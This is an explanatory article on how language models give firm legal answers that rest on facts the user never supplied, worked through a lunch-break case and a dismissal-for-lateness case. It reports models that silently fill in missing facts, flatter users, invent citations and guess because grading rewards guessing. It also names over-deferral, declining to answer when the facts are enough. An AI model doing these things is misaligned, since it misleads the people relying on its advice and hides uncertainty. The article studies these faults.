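# Unsupported legal conclusions from language models: how to find, measure and prevent assumed facts

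## What a legal conclusion needs from the facts

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer legal questions for tenants and employees as well as for lawyers and compliance officers. Whether conduct is lawful depends on what the law requires and on what happened. A model can state the law correctly and still reach a firm conclusion that depends on a fact nobody gave it, such as whether an employer enforced its attendance policy consistently. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang et al., 2026) calls this tendency "presumptuousness" and treats it as especially serious in law, where much of the work of attorneys, judges and administrators is deciding whether there is enough evidence to reach a conclusion at all.

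Suppose a manager in the United States writes: "Our warehouse staff take a 30-minute lunch break each shift, and we don't pay them for it. Is that allowed under federal law?" A model answers yes, because a meal period is not working time if staff are free from duty and have long enough to eat, and 30 minutes is ordinarily long enough. It concludes that the company's break meets this standard and need not be paid.

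The manager never wrote that the staff were free from duty. The answer is right if they leave the building, but probably wrong if they eat beside the loading bay and sign for deliveries.

### From rule to conclusion

American law schools teach a four-step scheme for legal analysis called IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion). *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out that IRAC has no letter for the facts, which leaves their role to the application step. A version that includes the facts has four steps: identify the rule, split it into requirements, match each requirement to a fact, and conclude.

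A federal regulation, *§ 785.19 Meal* in the eCFR (the government's online text), governs the lunch break. Two of its requirements matter here. The employee must be free from duty to eat a regular meal, and the break must be long enough, with 30 minutes ordinarily being sufficient. The manager's message includes the length of the break but nothing about whether the employee is free from duty.

Afane and colleagues put the matching step in symbols. Let *F* be the facts in the question and *R* the requirements in the legal materials. The gap is then

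*G* = {*r* ∈ *R* : the facts *F* do not satisfy *r*},

and a system should decide only when *G* is empty. In the lunch example *G* has one member, freedom from duty.

The formula needs refining, because a requirement can go unsatisfied in two ways. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and Satoh, in *Identifying Semantic Gaps between Legal Case Descriptions and Logical Fact Formulas*, distinguish conditions that the case description contradicts from conditions it does not mention. If the manager had written that staff serve customers throughout lunch, the facts would contradict the requirement that staff be free from duty, and a firm "you must pay" would follow. A rule that combines several requirements is satisfied only if all of them are met, so one contradicted requirement is enough for a firm no, even if the description does not mention the others.

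Facts also help determine which rule applies. *MASLegalBench* (2025), a test of legal reasoning, describes all four IRAC steps, including the choice of rule, as dependent on facts. A test question in *Thomson* (2026) concerns a goat that injured two farmhands, but omits who owned the goat and which state's law applies. Without knowing the state, nobody can list the requirements. The lunch break example has a milder form of the same problem. The regulation requires complete relief from duty, but according to the U.S. Department of Labor's official letter *FLSA2026-11* (2026), the agency and most courts reject that standard. They apply a "predominant benefit" test, based roughly on whether the break mainly serves the employee or the employer. Two federal appeals courts, the Ninth and Eleventh Circuits, still apply the stricter wording, so the warehouse's location could decide the case if the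 staff have some light duty at lunch.

A legal conclusion can have enough support without every fact that could conceivably matter. Under the test the Supreme Court set out in *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby*, a fact is material only if it might affect the outcome under the governing law. A material fact also does not need to appear word for word. *PROSE* (2026), which builds test cases by deleting facts from criminal case descriptions, warns against treating a condition as unsupported when a reader could still reasonably infer it from what remains. The law also supplies presumptions, which let a court take one fact as true on proof of another. In an example from the legal publisher Aspen Publishing, a battery claimant who cannot prove intent directly may show that the defendant knew with substantial certainty that contact would follow.

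The Labor Department's letter reaches a conclusion within such limits. A worker at a detention facility had a 60-minute unpaid meal period but had to walk three to seven minutes each way to the only place where staff could eat. The agency subtracted the walk, found 46 to 54 minutes left, and concluded that the employer need not pay. It inferred that staff were free from duty partly because it saw "no indication" that the employer made anyone work while eating. It stated that inference and warned that facts missing from the worker's letter might require a different conclusion. The letter also discusses *Naylor v. Securiguard*, in which guards spent up to 12 minutes of a 30-minute break travelling to and from the place where they had to eat. The appeals court held that a jury could find the remaining 18 minutes too short for a real meal period. Even the manager's 30 minutes, the one requirement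 that looked secure, therefore depends on staff not losing much of that time to travel.

The scheme is a way to check an answer, not a description of how judges think. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) notes that legal theorists dispute whether judges strictly follow the pattern of rule, fact and conclusion, and that several rules and facts may bear on one issue without matching one to one. Some standards, such as whether a pay cut was "unreasonable", require weighing many circumstances together. A missing circumstance can still change the result under such a standard, but it is harder to predict which one will.

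### Terms

The examples in the table continue the case of the warehouse lunch break.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement (lawyers also say "element") | One of the conditions a legal rule sets for its result | Staff must be free from duty while they eat |
| Material fact | A fact that could change the legal result if it were different | Whether staff sign for deliveries at lunch; the color of the canteen is not material |
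| Missing fact | A material fact that neither the prompt (the user's text) nor the supplied documents state | The manager wrote nothing about duties during lunch |
| Assumed fact | A missing fact that the answer treats as settled, openly or silently | "Your break meets this standard" |
| Supported conclusion | A conclusion whose every requirement is met by a stated fact, a fair inference from one, or a legal presumption | "You need not pay", after the manager adds that staff leave the floor and do no work for the full half hour |
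| Conditional answer | An answer that says how the result depends on each missing fact | "If staff do no work at lunch, you need not pay; if they handle deliveries, you probably must" |
| Deferral (many papers say "abstention") | Declining to conclude until someone supplies the missing facts | "I can't tell until I know whether staff have duties at lunch" |
| Over-deferral | Declining to conclude although the facts given are sufficient | The same reply after the manager has explained that staff do no work |
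| Sycophancy | Shifting an assessment towards what the user seems to want, for no reason in the facts or the law | "You must pay" turns into "you need not" because the manager hopes to save money |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right | Of the answers a model gives as "90% certain", about nine in ten are correct |
| Hallucination | Output presented as fact that is false or has no basis in the sources | A citation to a lunch-break case that no court ever decided |

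### Four faults that look alike

A legal answer may misstate the law, cite an authority that does not exist, rely on a false premise from the user, or assume a missing fact. Each of these errors needs a different check.

A reader can find a misstatement of law by checking the rule. For example, an answer might tell an employer that an "office manager" has no right to overtime because managers are exempt. A U.S. Department of Labor fact sheet explains that job titles do not determine exempt status, and that an employee's duties and salary must both meet all the requirements of the regulations. Misstating the rule can also hide a missing fact, because if the model leaves out the duties requirement, its version of the rule can be applied without knowing what the office manager does.

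Invented authorities have had the most publicity. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked models specific, checkable questions about random federal court cases, and the models gave false answers between 69% (ChatGPT 3.5) and 88% (Llama 2) of the time. Those were 2023 systems, so the rates are now only of historical interest. The paper's classification remains more useful. It separates output that conflicts with the prompt, output that departs from the training text, and output that is false about the world, though the study measured only the last. An assumed fact is closest to the first kind. It may happen to be true, and looking up every citation will not reveal it.

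A false premise is an error in the user's question. An employee might ask how to claim compensation for a missed lunch "since federal law guarantees us one", although federal law generally doesn't require meal breaks. Dahl and colleagues found that models often failed to correct mistaken assumptions like this.

False premises of fact are harder to handle because a model cannot check them in person, for example by inspecting a warehouse. Afane and colleagues instruct their system to treat stated facts as established unless another stated fact contradicts them, to treat unstated facts as unknown, and never to assume that missing information favors either side. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is more demanding. It has models interview simulated clients from 461 real court cases and penalizes a model that adopts the client's account where the court record differs. The first approach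 suits the assessment of a written file, and the second suits an interview in which the adviser can ask questions. In both settings, whether the stated facts support a conclusion is a separate question from whether those facts are true.

The warehouse answer states the law correctly, including the requirement of freedom from duty. Its fault is the clause "the company's break meets this standard", which reads like legal reasoning but makes a factual claim about the warehouse. If the answer had left out that clause and gone straight to "you need not pay", it would still have relied on the assumption, but a reader would have had no sentence to check.

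Afane and colleagues have evidence that AI systems can know the law and still draw conclusions the facts don't support. They gave four systems from late 2025 the same Colorado statutes and official guidance on unemployment benefits. On cases with complete facts, the systems reached the correct result 84% to 90% of the time. When the researchers withheld decisive facts, the systems recognized on average only 15% of the cases as undecidable. Real files are messier than cases with facts removed on purpose, and newer models may do better. Still, the legal materials were identical and the systems did well on complete cases, so ignorance of the law cannot explain most of the drop.

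### Sycophancy and gap-filling

Gap-filling, the habit of treating missing facts as settled, is easy to confuse with sycophancy because both can give a user an answer that is too favourable, but they differ in what changes the answer. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) calls a response sycophantic only if the user gives a cue (a belief, preference, assumption or self-image), the response shifts towards it, and the shift reduces truthfulness, scrutiny or appropriate doubt. A gap filled without a cue is therefore not sycophancy. Agreeing with the user is not always sycophantic either. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* notes that a user seeking legal advice may be right, and that the answer should change with the user's facts but never with the conclusion the user hopes for.

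A model can therefore assume a fact against the interest of the person asking. If a warehouse worker asks neutrally whether the company owes wages for lunch, and the model answers "no" because it assumes the worker has no duties then, the answer does not flatter the worker. In a similar result from the Colorado experiment, one system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of 139 incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. The claimant was not the user, so the result does not show a model assuming facts against its user's interest, but it does show a model filling gaps in a way that a tendency to please the claimant cannot explain.

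Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, found that models filled gaps even on questions that gave them little occasion to flatter the user. Two small models answered three-part questions on matters such as visa fees and university entry, with reference material that covered only some of the parts. They made unsupported claims on 71% and 90% of the uncovered parts. The gaps were in the reference material rather than the user's circumstances, and the pilot had only 30 cases, so the figures do not carry over to legal advice. Adding one instruction to answer only from the material cut the rates to 0% and 6%, which suggests that the models filled gaps by default more than because they were unable to avoid it.

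Sycophancy can occur even when no facts are missing. If the manager writes that staff serve customers all through lunch and adds "surely that's still a break", a model that agrees is deferring to the manager despite having every fact it needs. *Designed to Agree* discusses a lawsuit with allegations of this kind, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*. According to the insurer's complaint, Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim and later wanted to reopen it. Her lawyer refused and explained that she had signed a release. She gave his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it answered yes. If the complaint is accurate, the letter contained the decisive fact. The exchange alone cannot show how ChatGPT would have answered someone who asked without a grievance.

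The two faults occur together when a model fills in a missing fact the way the user would like. In one *DLawBench* session, a reluctant client with a complaint about an online report gave evasive answers about whether a photo was masked, what identifying details had appeared and where the report came from. The model, Kimi K2.6, resolved these unknowns in the client's favor, treating the report as fabricated and the photo as identifiable. Zhang and colleagues present the session as an example of how sycophancy emerges. That is plausible, though a model that fills gaps just to complete the story could have produced the same memo. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a second client with the same facts who wants the opposite conclusion.

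Whether researchers count this overlap depends on how they define sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) examines only questions to which the model demonstrably knows the answer when asked neutrally, to avoid mistaking ignorance for deference. A question that lacks a decisive fact has no correct yes-or-no answer, so it falls outside such a test. The definition from Li and colleagues would include it, because they list unjustified certainty among the harms. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) trace deference to a process models need anyway, which is revising an answer in light of what the user supplies. On their account, sycophancy on factual matters arises when a model gives a user's assertion more weight than the evidence for it deserves. A legal adviser has to take the client's facts into account, so training a model to discount whatever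 users tell it would be a poor remedy.

### How developers train a model

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to predict text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given all the earlier ones, which Dahl and colleagues write as Pr[*xₙ* | *x₁*, …, *xₙ₋₁*]. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that came next in the text becomes more probable. To answer a question, the model generates likely tokens one after another. The training objective does not measure whether the prompt contained the facts that a conclusion requires.

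In the second stage, developers train the model on ratings. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, so it can rate far more answers than people could read. If a task has a known solution, a program can rate the answers instead. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that are rated highly.

Ratings reflect the raters' tastes. *PARROT* (2025) reports an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of about 15,000 such comparisons, in which matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being chosen by about 6%. The effect on any one comparison is small, but training repeats the comparison many times, and *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that this pressure gradually turns agreeableness into something like a goal. Automated grading can also favor guessing, and *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) applies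 this argument to legal citations. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while admitting uncertainty earns zero.

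## Checking one compliance answer for assumed facts

A reader can check a confident legal answer using the user's message, the answer itself and some knowledge of the law, without knowing how the developer trained the model. Software can now run versions of this check, but a person can also do it by hand.

Suppose an employer writes: "One of our packers has been late three times this quarter. Our written attendance policy allows dismissal after three late arrivals in a quarter. Can we lawfully let her go?" The reply below is an invented example, not a model's output.

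> Yes, this dismissal is lawful. Employment is at will, so you may end it for any reason the law does not prohibit. Repeated lateness is a legitimate, non-discriminatory reason. Your written policy sets a limit of three late arrivals in a quarter, and this employee has reached it. Since you apply the policy to everyone in the same way, she would have no basis for a discrimination claim. I recommend recording the three dates and giving her written notice of the reason.

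### List the requirements

The warehouse's unpaid lunch break was lawful only if it met certain conditions. Dismissal in most of the United States starts from permission instead. Employment there is "at will", which means that either side may end it at any time unless a contract or a law prevents it. As Judge Martin wrote in *Luke v. University Health Services, Inc* (2021), quoting an earlier case, an employer may fire someone for "a good reason, a bad reason, a reason based on erroneous facts", as long as the reason is not discriminatory. Most of the requirements for a lawful dismissal are therefore things that must not be the case:

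- The packer was late three times in the quarter.
- The policy covers her and allows dismissal at this point.
- No statute requires the employer to show good cause.
- No contract requires it either.
- The employer is not dismissing her because of her race, sex or another protected characteristic.
- No law protects any of the late arrivals, for instance as medical leave.
- The employer is not punishing her for a complaint that the law protects.

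An at-will employer doesn't strictly need a policy or a correct count, but both are on the list because the answer relies on them as the reason for dismissal. Nothing in the employer's message points to the last five requirements, so a reader has to find them in the law, preferably before rereading the answer.

### Mark each requirement

The employer stated that the packer was late three times. We can fairly infer that the policy covers her, because an employer who cites a policy when asking about an employee normally means one that applies to that employee.

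American courts presume that a job with no fixed term is at will unless somebody produces a contract that says otherwise. That presumption helps only if the packer works in the United States, and the employer named no country or state, so the packer's location is a missing fact. Montana generally requires good cause for dismissal after a probationary period, and Britain requires a fair reason and a fair procedure for dismissing employees with enough service.

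The remaining requirements concern discrimination, protected lateness and retaliation. The message contains nothing about how the company treated other late employees, why the packer was late or whether she had complained about anything, so all three requirements count as missing.

### Underline the sentences that depend on a missing fact

Three sentences of the answer can stay as they are. One states the law that lateness is a legitimate reason, one repeats what the employer wrote about the limit of three, and one gives harmless advice to keep records.

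The checker underlines three passages. "Employment is at will" depends on where the packer works. The sentence that begins "Since you apply the policy to everyone in the same way" supplies a fact about the company's past conduct that the employer never mentioned. "Yes, this dismissal is lawful" depends on every missing fact, including any protected leave or recent complaint, neither of which the answer mentions.

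### Change each fact and see whether the result changes

For comparison, the number of late arrivals is a stated fact. Suppose the manager miscounted, and the packer was late only twice. In *Cynthia Fletcher v. JM Smucker Company* (2025), an Alabama technician similarly argued that her employer had added up her disciplinary points wrongly. The Eleventh Circuit was willing to assume that she was right, but it still ruled for the employer because she had not shown that the miscount had a discriminatory reason. The packer's employer took care to report the number of late arrivals, but that number may matter less to the result than what happened to other packers who came in late as often.

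No general rule of American law requires a private employer to enforce its attendance policy evenly. Federal law does prohibit *disparate treatment*. *Disparate Treatment* (2017), the Office of Compliance's legal outline for the offices of Congress, describes this as intentional discrimination, in which an employer takes action against people because they belong to a protected class. Those classes include race, color, sex, religion, national origin, disability and being 40 or older. Uneven enforcement is evidence of such discrimination. If the company dismisses a Black packer after a third late arrival but keeps white packers with the same record, a jury may infer that race explains the difference, because lateness cannot.

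Employers rarely announce a discriminatory motive, so most employees have to prove it indirectly. For such cases courts use three steps from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*, a Supreme Court decision of 1973:

1. The employee presents a *prima facie case*, meaning enough evidence to suggest discrimination if the employer offers no explanation. Judge Graves (2026), in *Bravo v. Dallas Independent School District*, lists four parts: the employee belongs to a protected class, was qualified for the job, suffered a harmful employment decision, and fared worse than similar employees outside the class. A prima facie case creates a presumption of discrimination, which the employer can rebut.
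2. The employer rebuts the presumption by giving a legitimate reason and producing some evidence for it. It does not have to persuade the court that this was its real reason.
3. The employee must then show that the reason is a *pretext*, a cover for discrimination. The Eleventh Circuit's *Shaw v. United States Postal Service* (2023) requires proof both that the stated reason was false and that discrimination was the real one.

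The illustrative answer is correct about the employer's part, since courts regularly accept lateness as a legitimate reason. Evidence of uneven enforcement is part of the employee's case, both before and after the employer gives that reason. On enforcement, the answer relies only on an assumption.

The usual evidence is a *comparator*, a coworker outside the protected class whom the employer treated better in similar circumstances. According to *Shaw*, a comparator will ordinarily have engaged in the same basic conduct under the same policy and the same supervisor, with a similar disciplinary history. The degree of similarity required depends on the case.

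### When uneven enforcement helps the employee

Michelle Lyons ran the Texas prison system's public information office. After a secretary reported irregularities in Lyons's timesheets, an investigator found several violations of the written timekeeping policy, and the agency demoted her. Lyons replied that Jason Clark, a man who worked under her, kept his time the same way. The agency investigated Clark too but did not demote him. She sued for sex discrimination, and the trial court granted the agency summary judgment, a ruling made without a trial when no material fact is genuinely disputed.

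The Fifth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Lyons v. Texas Department of Criminal Justice* (2014). Larry Fitzgerald, who had supervised Lyons before he retired, swore he had told her that she did not need to track her hours to the minute and could write down eight hours a day as long as she worked 40 hours a week. A jury could conclude from this and Clark's timesheets that the written policy had an unwritten exception for press officers and that the agency had ignored it only for Lyons. The judges wrote that "selective application of a facially neutral policy is evidence of pretext".

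Lyons won the chance of a trial, not the case itself, and the court left the opinion unpublished, so it counts as precedent only in limited circumstances. For someone checking an answer, Fitzgerald's statement is the most useful part of the case. Neither the trial court nor the agency's appeal brief had mentioned it. Without it, a reader would have seen a written policy and documented violations, much like what the packer's employer describes. The case also weakens the fair inference that the attendance policy covers the packer, because a policy can cover a worker on paper but not in practice.

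FindLaw's *Employers Must Enforce Policies Uniformly* describes a similar Eighth Circuit case against the manufacturer Kohler, which dismissed John Reynolds for clocking in at the wrong time. Reynolds testified that three white men did the same. The company had sometimes enforced such rules and sometimes ignored them. As in *Lyons*, the court reversed a summary judgment for the employer.

### When uneven enforcement does not help

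Ramonica Luke, a Black hospital worker in Georgia, lost her case even though she pointed to eight white coworkers who had attendance problems and kept their jobs. She said they worked under the same supervisor. Luke had been late more than 100 times between a written warning in January 2014 and a final one in September 2016. The hospital documented 32 late arrivals in the year before her dismissal.

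Judge Martin found that the coworkers differed from Luke in two material ways. Their supervisor had never suspected them of falsifying a time sheet, and no colleague had complained to her about their lateness. The hospital's personnel specialist could not confirm the falsification and approved the dismissal on attendance alone. The court still counted the suspicion as material because it had led the supervisor to recommend dismissal. This standard is demanding, since the court treated eight comparators as irrelevant partly because of an allegation the hospital could not prove.

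Other claims have failed because the leniency had no connection to a protected characteristic. The National Law Review's *Evidence That Similarly Situated Employees Included Those of the Same Race* (2017) reports an Indiana case in which a Black employee complained that he was scrutinized more closely than his coworkers. Some of the coworkers he named were also Black, so the court saw no link between race and any inconsistent treatment. In the Alabama technician's case, three of the five men she named had different supervisors from hers. The other two had broken only the attendance policy, while she had also broken safety, phone and COVID-19 rules.

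An employer can also become stricter over time. *Fifth Circuit Holds Regular Attendance Is Essential Even if Employer was Lenient* (Paindiris and Hamid) describes a railway that had tolerated a train dispatcher's absences. The court held that its leniency did not contradict its later position that the job required regular attendance. A company that has neglected its policy may therefore start to enforce it, though starting with one employee would look more suspicious than starting with everyone.

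Changing one fact at a time can miss facts that matter only in combination. If the only change is that other packers were late three times and kept their jobs, the dismissal may still be lawful. Its lawfulness becomes doubtful if those packers also differ from the dismissed packer in a protected characteristic and nothing in their records or supervision explains the leniency. Four missing yes-or-no facts give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and the checker can use the legal rule to choose which ones to test.

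Consistent enforcement can strengthen the employer's case in the same way. The Employer Handbook's *When Consistent Enforcement of Your FMLA Policy Is Your Best Discrimination Defense* (2026) covers a bus operator who sued for transgender discrimination after being dismissed for falsifying family leave. The employer had dismissed four other people for the same conduct at around the same time, and it won. If the packer's employer had a similar record, the sentence that the illustrative answer made up would become the best-supported part of that answer's reasoning.

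### Whether courts have changed the framework

The three steps have been challenged but are still in force as of December 2026. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, the Supreme Court (2025) described them as the traditional framework for claims that rest on circumstantial evidence. The lower courts had required the plaintiff, a heterosexual woman, to show "background circumstances" suggesting reverse discrimination, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*. The Supreme Court rejected that extra burden on members of majority groups. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, went further and wrote that lower courts were free to proceed without the framework.

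Two of the three judges in the Fifth Circuit's *Holloway v. Procter & Gamble Manufacturing Company* (2026) agreed with much of this criticism. Judge Ho, joined by Chief Judge Elrod, argued that the framework demands too much of employees before trial, when they should only need to show a genuine dispute about a material fact. Ho also objected that employees have to show that the employer's stated reason was a pretext, although the statute lets them win if discrimination was one motive among several. The panel still applied the framework because the court's earlier decisions required it to.

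The Supreme Court has so far left the framework in place. It turned down a challenge in January 2026 (Employment Law Worldview, *Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation*, 2026). It refused another request to revisit the framework in October (Law360, *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*), and in November it declined to review *Bravo*, the Dallas teacher's case (Law360, *Justices Turn Away Mexican American Teacher's Bias Suit*).

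*Bravo* shows that the same evidence can lead to different results in different states. The teacher had no comparator, and the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that this alone defeated his prima facie case. Judge Graves acknowledged that the Eleventh Circuit had let an employee without a comparator go to trial. The National Law Review's *Dare to Compare! 5th Circuit Reaffirms Comparator Requirement in Discrimination Cases* (2026) describes a growing divide among the circuits. A packer with other evidence of bias but no comparator might lose before trial in Texas and reach a jury in Florida. Even if the Supreme Court abandoned the three steps, a jury would still want to know why the company dismissed one late employee and kept another, so the missing fact would remain material.

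### Other facts the answer assumes

The law may protect the reason for the packer's three late arrivals, even though they might look simple in the attendance log. *Worker Fired for Being One Minute Late Advances FMLA Claim* (Rhodes, 2019) describes a Florida tax clerk who had taken family and medical leave. Her employer gave a point for each late arrival and fired her for returning one minute late from a break. A federal court let her claim under the leave statute go to trial.

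A medical explanation alone does not settle the question. Pospis Law's *Disability Discrimination Claim Properly Dismissed* (2026) reproduces a ruling against a federal employee with depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder whose employer dismissed her for repeated unexcused absences. The employer had counted her medical absences against her only when she did not request leave in advance, or missed work and then did not send proper documentation. She did not allege that her disability had kept her from following these procedures. In the packer's case, the employer should therefore find out what she told her supervisor and when, as well as why she was late.

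The attendance policy may contain more than the employer's one-sentence summary. JD Supra reports a case against the freight company XPO, whose policy required six "attendance events" in a rolling 12-month period. XPO dismissed an employee for leaving her shift early, and the Tenth Circuit found enough evidence of pretext for a jury. Waldman (2021) similarly writes, about a Walmart greeter's case, that dismissal for absenteeism may be a pretext if it conflicts with the employer's own policy. But skipping a step does not prove discrimination. The Eleventh Circuit upheld a ruling for an employer accused of bypassing its disciplinary procedure, according to The Employer Handbook's *Shifting Reasons and Skipped Steps* (2026).

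A union contract would change the question more. Such contracts usually allow dismissal only for "just cause", and arbitrators who apply that standard often ask whether the employer gave warnings and enforced the rule evenly. A packer with a union contract might therefore win by showing uneven enforcement, without any evidence about race or sex.

A recent complaint makes the order of events important. The Alabama technician lost her job seven days after complaining that her employer disciplined Black employees, but not white ones, for breaking COVID-19 rules. Timing that close can suggest retaliation, but she had missed a scheduled overtime shift after the complaint, and the Eleventh Circuit held that this new violation broke the inference. If the packer's third late arrival came after a complaint, her employer could make the same argument. The argument would be weaker if the packer had already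 been late three times and her manager did nothing about it until she complained.

### The result of the check

| What must be true | Status | If the fact were different | Question for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was late three times | Stated | An honest miscount would not by itself make the dismissal unlawful | None |
| The policy covers her and allows dismissal now | Fairly inferred | An unwritten exception or a skipped warning could be evidence of pretext | Does the policy require warnings first? Have supervisors tolerated lateness? |
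| No statute requires good cause | Missing, because it depends on location | In Montana the employer may need to show good cause | Where does she work? |
| No contract requires good cause | Presumed by law in most of the United States | A union contract would probably require just cause | Does a union or individual contract cover her? |
| Her race, sex or other protected characteristic is not the reason | Missing | If similar coworkers outside her protected class kept their jobs, a jury could find discrimination | Who else was late this often, who supervised them, and what happened to each? |
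| No law protects the late arrivals | Missing | Counting protected leave against her could be unlawful | Why was she late each time, and what did she tell her supervisor? |
| The dismissal does not punish a protected complaint | Missing | Close timing could suggest retaliation | Has she complained about anything, and was that before or after the third late arrival? |

The answer can now become a conditional one, again as an invented illustration:

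> I can't tell yet whether this dismissal would be lawful. In most US states you may dismiss an employee for being late three times if that is your real reason and no contract or law protects her. The dismissal could be unlawful if you kept similar employees of another race, sex or age who were late as often, if any of her late arrivals counts as protected leave, or if you are reacting to a complaint about discrimination. A union contract could also require more than a breach of the policy to dismiss her. Before you decide, I need to know where she works and whether a union or individual contract covers her. Does the policy require warnings, and did she get them? Who else has been late three times in a quarter over the past two years, who supervised them, and how did you respond? Why was she late each time, and had she asked for leave or mentioned a medical condition? Has she made any complaint,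 and when?

The revised answer keeps the correct law from the original and explains to the employer how each missing fact affects the decision. The chance that the dismissal is lawful depends on how common such problems are, which the list of requirements does not show.

The questions are about events and records because an employer could sincerely answer "yes" to "Do you apply the policy consistently?" without checking the records or knowing that one supervisor lets people come in ten minutes late. A lawyer or a model can assess consistency from a list of late employees and what happened to them.

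### The objection from burdens of proof

A lawyer might object that the original answer only does what courts do. A *burden of proof* determines who loses when the evidence does not settle a question, and in discrimination cases the burden of persuasion stays with the employee throughout. A court will therefore rule for the employer when the record contains nothing about how the employer enforced its policy.

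In *Holloway*, a case of this kind, a white employee named Brandon Holloway claimed that Procter & Gamble treated coworkers of another race better. He admitted that he had no firm evidence and that his claim came from how he and other people felt. He had also conducted no discovery on the point (the court procedures for obtaining documents or testimony from the company), and he lost. The objection is that if silence about enforcement favors the employer in court, a model may treat it the same way.

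The court in *Holloway* ruled that Holloway had failed to prove unequal treatment, but it did not find that the company treated everyone alike. The packer's employer asked whether the dismissal would be lawful, which depends on the employer's actual motive and on how it has treated other people. An employer that discriminates without leaving proof may win in court but has still violated the statute.

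Courts also apply the burden of proof after the parties have had a chance to collect evidence, when the judge has to decide for one of them. The packer's employer has not yet acted, and it holds the attendance records that would answer the question. An adviser who applies the burden of proof at this stage gives up the chance to check those records while that is still easy. The employee, who would carry the burden later, may have no access to them until she sues.

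In court, too, silence favors the employer only on some issues and at some stages of a lawsuit. Once an employee has made a prima facie case, an employer that gives no reason faces an unrebutted presumption of discrimination. The Office of Compliance cites a congressional office that was denied summary judgment because it never explained why it dismissed an employee. The office argued only that the person who dismissed her had also hired her. Judges considering summary judgment must also draw reasonable inferences in favor of the party opposing it, so Fitzgerald's statement could send Lyons's claim towards a trial.

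Scholars dispute this default even in court. Sandra Sperino, who studies discrimination law at the University of Missouri, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Two Justices Back Critics of Pretext in Job Discrimination Test* that courts give employers' stated reasons legal weight without full proof. On that view, a model that copies the court's default also copies a contested part of the procedure.

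The objection does hold for a different question. Suppose discovery has closed, and a lawyer uploads the complete record and asks whether the employee's claim will survive summary judgment. If the record contains no comparator or other evidence of bias, the gap counts against the employee, and a model should predict that she will probably lose. Answering "I need to know how the company treated others" would be over-deferral, because the lawyer is asking what the record can prove. The model should give the lawyer a firm answer and the employer a conditional one, even though the same fact is missing in both cases.

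### When a stated assumption is enough

Lawyers work from assumptions and could give little useful advice otherwise. The Labor Department stated its assumption in its letter on meal breaks. The packer's employer could use an answer like that if it could tell at once whether the assumption was true.

"I assume that she works in a US state other than Montana" passes this test. Any employer can confirm it without legal knowledge, and one in Montana will immediately see that it is wrong. A stated assumption about a union contract is almost as safe, because a company normally knows whether it has signed one. The law presumes that employment is at will, so these are reasonable starting points, and stating them takes one sentence.

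"I assume that the dismissal is not discriminatory" fails because it assumes the legal conclusion the employer wanted help with. "I assume that you enforce the policy consistently" is at least about facts, but the employer may not know what counts as consistent. The Texas agency compared Lyons's timesheets with its written policy, but the appeals court thought a jury might reasonably compare them with what her supervisor had allowed. An employer can misjudge its own consistency in the same way, so the adviser should ask for the records.

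The consequences of a mistake also matter. This employer is about to dismiss someone, and a wrong assumption could leave the packer without her income and the company facing a lawsuit. Checking the attendance records might delay the decision by a day. If the employer only wanted to know whether the policy was worth keeping, a general answer with stated assumptions would be enough, because nobody would immediately lose a job over it.

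## Why models fill in missing facts and readers do not notice

The packer's employer never mentioned how the company treated other late employees, but the illustrative answer filled in that fact in half a sentence. At least five features of how developers train and test models could encourage this, and all five can operate at once. Most of the evidence for them comes from mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, and much less from law.

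### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models hallucinate because of how developers grade them. In their example, two models have similar knowledge, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses. If only a correct answer earns a point, the model that guesses scores higher. They also prove that under such grading, declining to answer is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer.

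Suppose a law test included the packer's dismissal, left out how the company had treated other employees, and had a one-word answer key. If a model puts the chance that the key is "lawful" at 60%, it can expect these average scores:

| Response | If a wrong answer costs nothing | If a wrong answer costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| "Lawful" | 0.6 | 0.6 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.6 |
| "Unlawful" | 0.4 | 0.4 − (0.6 × 3) = −1.4 |
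| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| "It depends on how you treated other late employees" | 0 | 0 |

The last response is the best advice, but under ordinary grading it scores no better than a blank answer. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question that a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence it should have before answering. Setting *t* to 75% gives the 3-point penalty in the table (the paper misprints it as 2).

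Kalai and colleagues also looked at ten widely used benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. Nine marked answers simply right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score below a fair answer with invented facts. None of the ten is a dedicated law test. The researchers proved which strategy is best for a test-taker and surveyed the tests, but they did not train the same model under both kinds of grading to see whether one made it guess less.

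Their account of the first training stage also applies to missing facts. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has rarely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after that stage. A particular company's record of enforcing its attendance policy probably appears nowhere in the training text, so the model can only draw on what employers generally write about themselves, which is that they treat everyone alike.

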